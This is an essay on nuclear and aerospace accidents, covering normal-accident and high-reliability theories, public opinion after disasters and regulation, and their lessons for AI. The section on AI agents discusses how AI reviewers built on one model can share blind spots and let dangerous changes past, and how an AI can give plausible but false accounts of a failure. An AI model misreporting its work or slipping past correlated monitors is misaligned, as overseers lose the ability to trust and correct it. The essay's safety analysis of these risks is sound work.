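More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the trivial ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell an hour and a half behind and at one point jammed. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived worked out that the relief valve was leaking, and the staff closed a second valve behind it. By then much of the core was out of the water. When engineers opened the reactor in the 1980s, they found that about half of the core had melted and that roughly 20 tonnes had run to the bottom of the steel vessel, which held.

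Very little radiation escaped. The Commission put the release of radioactive iodine at 13 to 17 curies, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling loop. The two million people living around the plant received an average of about one millirem each, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. But on the third day a supervisor vented radioactive gas, and officials mistook a high reading taken directly above the plant for an off-site one. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident.

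*Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), an engineer's summary of the accident, classes it as a near miss and puts its cost at $973 million. It is hard to say how close the accident came to disaster. Perrow thought the plant had come close to a disastrous release of radioactivity. The core was in a worse state than anyone knew in 1979, but the reactor vessel survived. The concrete building around it also survived, despite a hydrogen burn on the first afternoon that raised the pressure inside the building to about half its design limit.

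### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, almost the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they shut off the leak after about 20 minutes, so the core was not damaged.

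Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) traces the warning through the company. An engineer named Kelley investigated at Davis-Besse and proposed telling every plant with this equipment not to cut the cooling. His superior, Dunn, took up the proposal. An internal memo warned that if the plant had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have lost its covering of water. The proposal went to the customer service department, whose manager, Karrasch, said he had passed it to two subordinates. Neither remembered seeing it. Months later, a colleague asked Karrasch about it at the water cooler. Karrasch said something like "no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, and the colleague was unsure which problem he meant.

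An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, also worked out the danger on paper and sent his analysis to the NRC and the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. An NRC official raised a similar concern in January 1978. None of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Babcock & Wilcox sent the instruction to all its customers soon after the accident.

Perrow is fairly forgiving of the company. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and nobody had a good system for analysing them. Some of the company's experts also believed that leaving the pumps on could itself do serious damage. They had a point, since the new instruction proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the company changed it to something closer to the old one.

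### What the accident changed

In a CBS News and *New York Times* poll in July 1977, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants. In April 1979, just after the accident, 46% did. Some of that fall may have come before the accident, since the polls were 21 months apart. Approval fell further after Chernobyl and was back to 57% by 2008. In 2025 Gallup found, with a slightly different question, that 61% favoured nuclear energy. (In 2024 the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, agreed to reopen it and sell the electricity to Microsoft for its data centres.)

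Orders for nuclear plants in America had collapsed years before the accident, which is often blamed for stopping their construction. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only 13 in the four years from 1975 to 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, while construction costs and interest rates were rising. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, and placed no new orders for about 30 years after 1978. The accident made the decline worse, because the NRC stopped granting operating licences for about a year and demanded expensive changes to half-built plants, whose owners were paying interest on large loans. Even so, enough reactors were already under construction for the nuclear share of American electricity to rise from about 11% in 1979 to about 20% in the early 1990s.

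The effect on regulation is much clearer. In *Three Mile Island*, J. Samuel Walker, the NRC's historian, calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The Commission found that the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and neglected small leaks, which were much more likely and could do as much damage. The NRC then required better control rooms and operator training. It now bases at least two inspectors at each plant and runs a centre that takes emergency calls around the clock.

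Within nine months of the accident, the industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant and report privately to the head of the company. Executives co-operated partly because they expected an accident at any one plant to threaten the whole industry. The institute also circulates fault reports among plants, as should have happened with the Davis-Besse warning.

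In 1980 the NRC began to require approved emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a plant, and operators now practise them with state and local officials. The rule also gave local governments a near-veto. On Long Island, the county refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant, and the plant's owner gave up a finished reactor that had cost more than $5 billion.

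These reforms probably reduced the risk. American plants produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1979 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. No commercial reactor in the country has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island. But the alarm about nuclear power may have caused deaths, because utilities went on burning coal, and smoke from coal has killed far more Americans than nuclear power has.

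### Perrow's normal accidents

Babcock & Wilcox blamed the operators, and the Commission mostly did too. Perrow thought this missed the point. The operators had followed their training and relied on misleading instruments, and he doubted that better operators would have prevented every such accident. He called it a "normal accident", meaning that certain systems will sooner or later produce such accidents, though not necessarily often, because of how they are built, however hard people try to prevent them.

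In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Each would have been easy to deal with alone, but together they produced a situation that nobody in the control room understood. A system is prone to this when it has complex interactions, meaning that its parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. An operator testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves, and that one or two would be in the wrong position at times. Even 1,000 valves make almost 500,000 possible pairs, too many for anyone to train for.

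Tight coupling then makes the confusion dangerous. In a tightly coupled system, one failure spreads to the next part before anyone can step in. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, while some other designs allowed 15 or 30. Perrow classified whole industries by these two properties:

| | Mostly simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
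| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |

Complexity alone does little harm. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but there is time to deal with them. If a lecturer falls ill, somebody else can give the lecture next week. When a dam fails, there may be no time to stop the water, but everyone understands what is happening. In an accident at a nuclear plant, the staff may not understand what is happening and may have too little time to respond.

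Each added safety device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. The plant at Three Mile Island had installed the misleading light after an earlier failure of the same valve, and without the light the operators might have checked the valve sooner. The plant's backup cooling route was so likely to leak that a supervisor chose to vent radioactive gas rather than rely on it. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added for safety came loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

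Perrow thought better management might not help either, because these systems need two opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control, so that everyone follows a fixed procedure at once, but complex interactions require people on the spot who can depart from the procedure when something strange happens. He saw no good way to have both, and concluded that society should redesign, shrink or give up the most dangerous systems.

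### Can good organisation keep such systems safe?

In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began to study organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and the Navy's aircraft carriers. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists traits that these organisations share, including leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training and a culture of watching for trouble.

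They also seem to have escaped Perrow's dilemma. Leaders set the goals centrally and train everyone in them so thoroughly that people on the spot can make many decisions themselves. On a carrier, the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing if they notice something wrong.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories on America's nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and every reason to be careful, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. If good organisation could make any dangerous system safe, it should have done so here. But Sagan searched the archives and found near misses that outsiders had not known about.

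One of them happened during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead of the sabotage alarm. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

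Sagan concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth, and his summary of the research, *Limits of safety*, gives several reasons. Backup devices often share a hidden weakness, so one cause disables them all. Failures spread quickly. People in an organisation also have their own interests to protect, which limits what they learn from accidents. A defender of high-reliability theory could reply that the safeguards worked, because none of the near misses ended in a nuclear explosion. Sagan's evidence doesn't show whether the safeguards or luck prevented one.

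Part of the dispute is about time. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the theories by pointing out that an accident can be inevitable in the long run and still be unlikely within the life of the system. A plant with a 0.1% chance of disaster each year has about a 4% chance of one in 40 years, while a plant with a 5% chance each year has an 87% chance. Perrow would be right to call an accident inevitable at both plants in the long run, but only the second plant should obviously close.

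The American nuclear industry after 1979 is better evidence that good organisation can prevent accidents than anything Sagan looked at. Perrow wrote in 1981 that people should expect about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in the next five years. "Near accident" is too vague to say whether he was right, but American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. There have still been serious problems. In 2002, after more than twenty years of the new inspections, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick.

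That was a failure to do maintenance rather than a normal accident. Perrow writes that some of the worst disasters of the time, including Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, also came from large, avoidable mistakes. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, go further and include Three Mile Island. They say it is a misconception that such disasters come from unforeseeable interactions, because people knew of the hazards beforehand and did not act on them. Davis-Besse mostly supports their view. Relief valves of this kind had failed at least eleven times at other plants before the accident, and several engineers had predicted what the operators would do. Perrow is right that the warning is easier to pick out afterwards, but complexity does not deserve all the blame, because the company took nearly a year and a half to answer its own engineers.

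Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, disagrees with both camps. With Nicolas Dulac and Karen Marais, she argues in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Air traffic control shows why the findings might not carry over. Perrow notes that it became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in separate lanes, a set distance apart. Its good record may therefore owe as much to this separation as to the controllers.

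### AI agents that share the same systems

Perrow himself suggested adding software failures to his list of risky systems. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018) that AI belongs there too. He wrote that even AI built for a narrow task often runs in opaque, tightly coupled networks under competitive pressure, so failures can spread quickly and may be hard to detect in time. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues drew on Maas's work in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which warned of knock-on effects when many AI agents acting for individual users interact. Critch and Krueger suggested in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that researchers might develop similar theories for many AI systems serving many different people.

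Dietterich (2018) started from the rival theory, arguing in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, the AI and the people working with it must function together as a high-reliability organisation. Williams and Yampolskiy used both theories and took a warning from Three Mile Island, where conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion in the control room. They argue that an AI system that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to fix than one that gives a plausible but false explanation.

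An outage at Amazon in October 2025 shows what a normal accident among AI agents might look like, although the programs involved were simpler and followed fixed rules. Amazon rents out computing to much of the internet. One of its programs drew up lists of network addresses for a widely used database, and three identical programs in different locations applied the lists, so that the work could continue if one failed. On the night of 19 October, one of the three ran unusually slowly and applied an old list just after another had applied a newer one. The faster program then deleted old lists, as it was supposed to, including the one now in use.

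The database no longer had an address, so other software could not find it. The programs could not repair the fault, so engineers had to do it by hand. In the meantime, other Amazon services that depended on the database had failed, along with apps such as Signal and Snapchat. Full recovery took about 15 hours.

This fits Perrow's theory better than Three Mile Island does. Each program worked as intended, nobody had foreseen the combination, and the extra copies kept for safety made that combination possible. Williams and Yampolskiy also mention bots that kept undoing each other's edits to Wikipedia articles. Those interactions were unplanned too, but they did little harm because anyone can restore an earlier version of an article.

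If AI agents did this work, one might update the addresses, another delete old files and a third watch for faults. An agent might notice the missing address and restore it in seconds, like the newcomer who spotted the leaking valve. It might also misread the situation and delete something else, much as the operators cut the cooling. After the actual failure, Amazon's engineers could trace the exact sequence of events and prevent it from happening again. That would be harder with agents, which may act differently each time.

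Extra agents may also provide less protection than they seem to. If three reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous changes, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of those changes will get past all three. But if the reviewers all run on the same model, they may miss the same changes, and close to 10% could get through. Sagan found this kind of hidden shared weakness in the backup devices for nuclear weapons.

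Perrow's pessimism is less convincing for most software than for reactors, because software is much easier to decouple. A company can give each agent its own password, delay deletions by a day, limit how much an agent may change in an hour and keep copies of everything. None of this requires predicting the particular accident. But these measures slow the agents down, and companies use agents largely for their speed. They also won't help much when an agent's actions are hard to reverse, such as switching off part of a power grid or sending money abroad.

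High-reliability methods may be harder to transfer. An aircraft carrier's crew practise on equipment that changes little from year to year, but AI companies release new models every few months. Operators' experience with one model may mislead them about the next. Some of Kroll and colleagues' recommendations do not depend on a stable system, such as appointing senior safety staff, examining near misses and rewarding people who habitually find fault. At Babcock & Wilcox, Kelley and Dunn had found the fault, but they did not have the authority to write to the company's customers.

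## Chernobyl, 1986: what a single catastrophe did to opinion and law

Opposition to nuclear power rose after Chernobyl in every Western country where pollsters measured it, but few governments abandoned the technology. Italy closed its reactors, while France kept building new ones. Chernobyl's other three reactors resumed producing electricity, and the last ran until December 2000. Anyone who expects a disaster to bring regulation of AI, as Stuart Russell's unnamed executive does, has to explain why neighbouring countries responded so differently to the same accident.

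### The explosion and the first explanations

On the night of 25 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were preparing to test whether, in a power cut, the turbine's remaining spin could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The regional grid controller had delayed the test for hours, so it fell to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The reactor's power fell almost to zero, and to raise it again the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons.

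The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that is unstable at low power because boiling in its cooling water speeds up the reaction, which boils more water. Its control rods also had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. As a rod went in, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly raised the power there. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1:23 a.m., the rods started to go in together, the power surged, and the reactor blew apart within seconds. It had no containment building like the one that survived at Three Mile Island.

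Some Soviet officials already knew about the rods. According to Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, engineers documented the effect in December 1983 while testing two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the one at Chernobyl that later exploded. In February 1984, Ignalina's operators described it in a letter to Moscow and several other plants, including Chernobyl. The enthusiasts' site Forgotten Chernobyl has published a translation of the letter. The authorities planned to modify such reactors, but did so slowly or not at all. Like the engineers who investigated Davis-Besse, the people who found the fault could not get anyone to fix it in time.

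The Soviet government said nothing in public for more than two days. Pripyat, the town of nearly 50,000 beside the plant, carried on as normal for a day and a half before the authorities evacuated it. On 28 April radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a short statement. Sweden and Denmark called the silence irresponsible and dangerous, according to the CIA.

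In August, Soviet scientists told a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna that the operators had caused the disaster by breaking the rules. But *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) reports that the head of the government's own investigation had already told the Politburo, on 3 July, that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". Nuclear Engineering International recounts that Western nuclear professionals largely endorsed the Soviet explanation while stressing how much their own reactors differed. The IAEA's advisers shifted the emphasis from the operators to the faulty control rods only in response to new Soviet studies, which IAEA (1993) describes. After a large AI accident, the developer and its competitors might likewise share an interest in blaming whoever was using the system.

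### How many people died

Two workers died within hours, and 28 plant workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness over the next few months. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, mostly from contaminated milk, and 15 of them had died by 2005. That year eight UN agencies and the governments of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia estimated that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 people with the highest doses. The World Health Organization later added up to 5,000 deaths among millions of people in less contaminated areas. Two British scientists working for the Greens in the European Parliament put the worldwide total at 30,000 to 60,000. A book by three scientists from Russia and Belarus claims almost a million, but it was not peer reviewed and specialists have widely rejected its methods.

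Nearly all the deaths in these totals are calculated rather than counted. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) explains the method, which starts from the collective dose (the average dose multiplied by the number of people who receive it) and assumes roughly one fatal cancer for every 50 to 100 units. Poland's collective dose was about 150,000 units, which implies 1,500 to 3,000 deaths over 50 years. The worldwide estimate was as high as 28,000.

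The true figure could also be close to zero outside the worst-hit areas, because scientists derived the ratio from people who received high doses, such as survivors of Hiroshima, and very low doses may do no harm. Counting deaths will not settle the matter, because even 28,000 would add less than 0.02% to the cancer deaths expected in most places. Much of the disagreement is about whether to count tiny doses spread over hundreds of millions of people.

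### How far opinion moved, and for how long

Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl* reports that opposition to West Germany's nuclear programme rose from 46% in 1982 to 69% shortly after the accident. In Britain, the share of people who wanted either no more nuclear stations or the existing ones closed rose from 53% in March 1986 to 75% in May. Hohenemser and Renn compared polls from 11 countries and found that opposition rose by about 30 percentage points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, but by only 12 in France and 6 in the United States. A year later, almost half the increase remained.

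They also found that opposition had risen most in the countries with the highest average doses. The correlation was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and they concluded that the public had judged the danger surprisingly well. But the comparison covered only about ten countries, and their governments had also reacted differently. By official estimates, precautions such as food bans halved the average first-year dose in Austria and hardly changed it in France. People may have been responding to the precautions as much as to the fallout.

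Personal fear did not explain most of the opposition either. In a German survey that Renn cites, only 15% of people expected the fallout to harm their own health, yet more than 70% wanted to ban nuclear power or at least stop its growth. A quarter thought an average German reactor was as likely to have an accident as Chernobyl's, despite what the industry said about the differences between them.

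Greece received a fairly modest radiation dose, but up to 30% of Greeks had held no opinion on nuclear power before the accident. Hohenemser and Renn suggest that undecided people who turn against a technology after an accident tend to stay against it, while many former supporters waver and then return to their old view. In *The divergent social attitudes toward nuclear energy across Europe*, Franchino (2014) analysed 11 surveys of more than 100,000 Europeans from 1978 to 2008 and found that five years after Chernobyl, attitudes were back to their earlier level in some countries but not in others.

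Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* uses two of the same surveys to compare countries over a longer period. The first two columns of figures below show the percentage of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile, so a positive number means opponents outnumbered supporters. The last column compares nuclear power's share of electricity in 1988 with the share the government had planned in 1974.

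| Country | 1978 | 1987 | Change in points | Share of plan achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | −24 | 46 | +70 | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | +52 | 0% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | +33 | 44% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | +8 | 72% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | +1 | 11% |
| France | 2 | −3 | −5 | 103% |
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | −6 | 132% |

The period includes Three Mile Island, so Chernobyl cannot explain all of this. Still, the French were slightly more favourable to nuclear power a year after the worst accident in its history than they had been nine years earlier. Koopmans and Duyvendak think that opinion followed policy. In their view, where protesters had stopped or slowed construction, people took that as proof that nuclear power was a problem, and where construction went ahead regardless, they came to accept it. This fits France, Belgium and Denmark, whose parliament had dropped its nuclear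 plans in 1985. It fits Italy badly, because Italians turned against nuclear power while their government still had working reactors and plans for more.

### Why Italy stopped and France did not

After Chernobyl, opponents of nuclear power in Italy collected the 500,000 signatures needed to force a referendum on repealing a law. The ballot in November 1987 included three nuclear questions, none of them about whether to close the reactors. The most important was whether to abolish the state's power to impose a power station on an unwilling town, and about 80% voted to abolish it. The main parties treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and by 1990 Italy had shut its last reactors.

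French opponents had no such instrument. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes the French protests of the 1970s as just as widespread and intense as those elsewhere, but the courts, parties and local governments could not turn them into policy. The Socialists had supported the movement in opposition, but after taking power in 1981 they continued the nuclear programme almost unchanged. After Chernobyl, the French authorities played down the fallout. At Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, children could not play on the grass, while across the bridge in Strasbourg officials declared that lettuces much like those in Kehl were harmless. Although 63% of French people did not believe their government was telling the truth, according to Hohenemser and Renn, it kept building nuclear plants.

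A less political explanation is that some countries relied on nuclear power more than others. Italy got less than 5% of its electricity from its reactors and could import more electricity, much of it from French reactors. France got about 70% from its own and had no quick way to replace it. Belgium relied on nuclear power almost as heavily and also kept it. Both explanations are probably right, and they are hard to separate because the countries with weak opposition had built the most reactors. If reliance matters this much, governments will find it harder to give up AI after an accident in 2030 than they would today.

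In some countries a small concession was enough to keep protest small. The Dutch government, facing an election when the accident happened, quickly postponed a decision on two new power stations, and the few rallies that followed drew only a few dozen people. The West German federal government, by contrast, refused to give way, even though 80,000 people had demonstrated against a planned reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf less than a month before the accident. Protest there surged but closed no reactors at the time. However, the Social Democrats, then in opposition, adopted a policy of giving up nuclear power within ten years.

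### Fukushima as a second test

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people in Japan and knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation. Europe received almost no fallout, so differences in exposure can't explain why its governments reacted so differently.

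Angela Merkel's government in Germany had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors only months before, by an average of 12 years. Within days of the accident it suspended the extension and took the oldest ones offline. Two weeks later the Greens won the leadership of Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed for almost 60 years. In June parliament voted to close eight reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. (The last three ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.)

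This was less sudden than it looked, because a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 that would have closed the last reactor in about the same year. Fukushima brought Germany's exit forward by more than a decade compared with the law in force when the tsunami struck, but changed it only slightly compared with the 2002 law.

After Fukushima, Britain asked its chief nuclear inspector for a review. He found no reason to curtail the country's nuclear plants, and within months the government confirmed the sites for new ones. In Franchino's account, the accident seems only to have delayed the British programme. The environmental writer George Monbiot said Fukushima had converted him to nuclear power, because a huge earthquake and tsunami had hit an old plant with poor safety features and, as far as anyone then knew, nobody had received a lethal dose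 of radiation.

### What a disaster needs in order to change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, the best-known scholar of focusing events, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States in *After Disaster*. By his definition, the public and policymakers must learn of a focusing event at almost the same time. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals and contaminated a huge area, but the Soviet Union kept the accident secret, so it could not be a focusing event for anyone else.

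Birkland found that a disaster has more effect when an organised group is ready to use it. Earthquake engineers and scientists had long pressed for better building standards, and they got a hearing after each large earthquake. Hurricanes did as much damage, but no comparable group campaigned about them, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. Nuclear power had organised groups on both sides. An accident helped the opponents, but the industry fought back, and the two sides often reached a stalemate.

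Having a proposal ready also helps. Congress had argued for some 14 years over a law to make oil companies pay for spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which also required new tankers to have double hulls. John Kingdon, another political scientist, called such a moment a policy window. These windows close quickly, so people with a finished proposal have a large advantage over those who start writing one after the disaster.

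Germany in 2011 had a large anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s, a Green party that was winning votes from the government, and a phase-out law that parliament could more or less restore. Britain had a weak anti-nuclear movement, one Green member of parliament, and a settled policy of building reactors to cut carbon emissions. *Radioactive reversal* (2017), a dissertation on Fukushima as a focusing event, lists France, China and Russia among the countries that did not turn against nuclear power. In China and Russia, opponents had little freedom to organise.

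How people respond to an accident also depends on their existing opinions. Franchino found that in most countries with nuclear power, people on the left and right changed their minds less after an accident than people in the centre did, probably because people accept evidence that supports their beliefs and look for flaws in evidence that doesn't. An accident can therefore shift the overall balance of opinion without persuading people who hold firm views.

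A theory with so many conditions can fit almost any outcome after the event. Researchers may also be tempted to credit a disaster with decisions that were already being made. After Chernobyl, Sweden confirmed that it would close its 12 reactors by 2010, but the CIA noted that this plan followed a 1980 referendum and that ministers had proposed a ban on new reactors before the accident.

Countries can also reverse decisions to give up nuclear power. Sweden still had six reactors running after 2020. According to the Századvég Foundation, a Hungarian think tank, Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands have turned from closing reactors to extending their lives or planning new ones. Italy, which rejected nuclear power again in a referendum three months after Fukushima, now plans to build reactors.

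### Does regulation need a disaster?

Governments wrote two treaties within five months of Chernobyl. One requires a country to tell others immediately about a nuclear accident that could send harmful radiation across their borders, and the other arranges emergency help. Both addressed what had gone wrong in April, and the Soviet Union signed them. The drafters could work so fast because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which they could turn into law.

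The treaties did nothing to make reactors safer. Governments didn't adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994. Its members report on their own plants and question each other's reports every three years, but there are no inspectors or penalties. The worst nuclear accident produced no stronger agreement between governments, so Russell's executive may be expecting too much from an AI disaster. National rules changed more, but as Italy and Germany show, a frightened public may demand that a technology be abandoned rather than regulated.

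Governments have also regulated technologies without a disaster prompting them. The United States required licences for nuclear reactors before it had any commercial ones. In 1974 leading biologists paused some experiments that combined the DNA of different species, and two years later the American government issued safety rules for such work, though nobody had been hurt. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and California passed its AI safety law, SB 53, in 2025, neither in response to an AI disaster.

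A defender of the executive could answer that these rules were mild or cheap to follow, and that no government will impose expensive ones on an industry in a race until people have died. The AI Act gives this some support, since the European Commission proposed delaying some of its main obligations before they took effect. But the Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good counterexample, because it bound competing companies in rival countries to cut their production of CFCs, the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, which were destroying the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. There had been no disaster, only a warning in 1985, when British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring.

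The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can restrain a profitable industry on evidence alone, though AI looks like a harder case. The CFC producers were fairly few, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes, whereas AI companies have no safer product to switch to. The executive's claim is a reasonable description of what is likely in a race, but history does not support it as a rule. Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan even for someone who accepts the claim, because a disaster will most help people who have already drafted a law and organised support for it.

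### What an overreaction can cost

Some of the harm from Chernobyl came from fear rather than radiation. Renn mentions reports that abortions rose suddenly in Austria and Italy. Epidemiologists in Greece estimated that women there ended about 2,500 otherwise wanted pregnancies, although the doses were far too low to harm a foetus. After Fukushima, Japanese officials attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation, many of them among elderly people moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. Some evacuation was clearly necessary, but much of the harm came from how long it lasted and how badly the authorities handled it.

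The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima. They used hourly data from power plants to model how the electricity system would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost output. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and cost $12 billion a year in total. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the cost estimate to 3 to 8 billion euros, still mostly from deaths. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato calculated in 2019 that Germany and Japan together could have prevented about 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting fossil fuels instead of nuclear power.

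If the closures caused 1,100 deaths a year, they would have to prevent a Chernobyl-scale accident about once every eight years to offset those deaths, using the World Health Organization's upper figure of 9,000 deaths from Chernobyl. Using 60,000, the highest of the more credible estimates, they would have to prevent one every 55 years, and no German reactor had ever had an accident close to that scale.

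Germany's renewable power grew by more than its nuclear power shrank over the decade, and coal use fell. Critics cite this against the estimate, but the same wind and solar power could have replaced coal instead of reactors. A better objection is that Germany might have built fewer wind turbines if the reactors had kept running, because the parties that pushed hardest for renewable power also wanted to end nuclear power, though nobody can test this. The comparison with a Germany that kept all its reactors also counts some closures that the 2002 law would have brought about without Fukushima.

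The 1,100 deaths a year are a statistical estimate, like most of those from Chernobyl. Researchers multiply a small extra risk by a large population, so anyone who doubts the 4,000 projected cancers on those grounds has the same reason to doubt the 1,100 deaths. But the evidence on air pollution is stronger, because researchers have studied death rates directly in large populations breathing ordinary city air. The exact number is uncertain, but the closures very probably killed more people than they saved.

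Hardly any German could name one of those people, which makes an overreaction hard to correct. If every American state had banned robotaxis after the Cruise crash in 2023, human drivers would since have caused perhaps a few dozen more crashes with serious injuries, going by Waymo's figures. Those crashes would have been scattered over three years and many cities, and nobody would have connected them with the ban.

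## Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX: organisations that grew used to warning signs

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the NASA managers in charge of the space shuttle's boosters had known for years about the fault that led to the loss of Challenger. They examined new damage after repeated flights, and each time they found a reason to fly again. In a 1996 book about the disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat breaches of its own safety norms as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Other researchers have since applied the idea to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and, more recently, to AI companies.

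### How damage to the shuttle became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two solid-fuel boosters helped to lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol built each booster from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring. On Challenger, the gas burned through a joint in the right-hand booster.

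The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the fault to 1977, when a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo, and the Commission could find no reply. By the end of 1982, NASA had accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. Its own rules required a working backup, but it waived that requirement for the boosters less than a week before the next launch.

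Meanwhile the shuttle kept coming home, and inspectors kept finding damage in the boosters that ships recovered from the sea.

| Flight | What inspectors found | Why NASA flew again |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
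| January 1985 | Gas had got past main rings and heated a backup ring | The exposure was short and there was a backup |
| April 1985 | A main ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had eroded the backup | Managers blamed a weak leak test and strengthened it |

The first O-ring erosion was a surprise, but by 1984 erosion was expected, up to a limit. The margin between that limit and the laboratory result was about 5%. A year later, one ring eroded to almost twice the limit. That should have discredited the calculation behind the limit, but managers treated the ring as a special case because it came from a different kind of joint, near the nozzle. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that if the analysis had failed for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other.

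Reviewers also asked whether new damage was within past experience. Whenever a flight survived worse damage, that damage became part of past experience, so the standard for the next flight was looser. The leak test also made damage more common, because at the higher pressure it blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. Damage to the joints between segments rose from one of the first nine flights to more than half of later ones. Both NASA and Thiokol knew about this effect.

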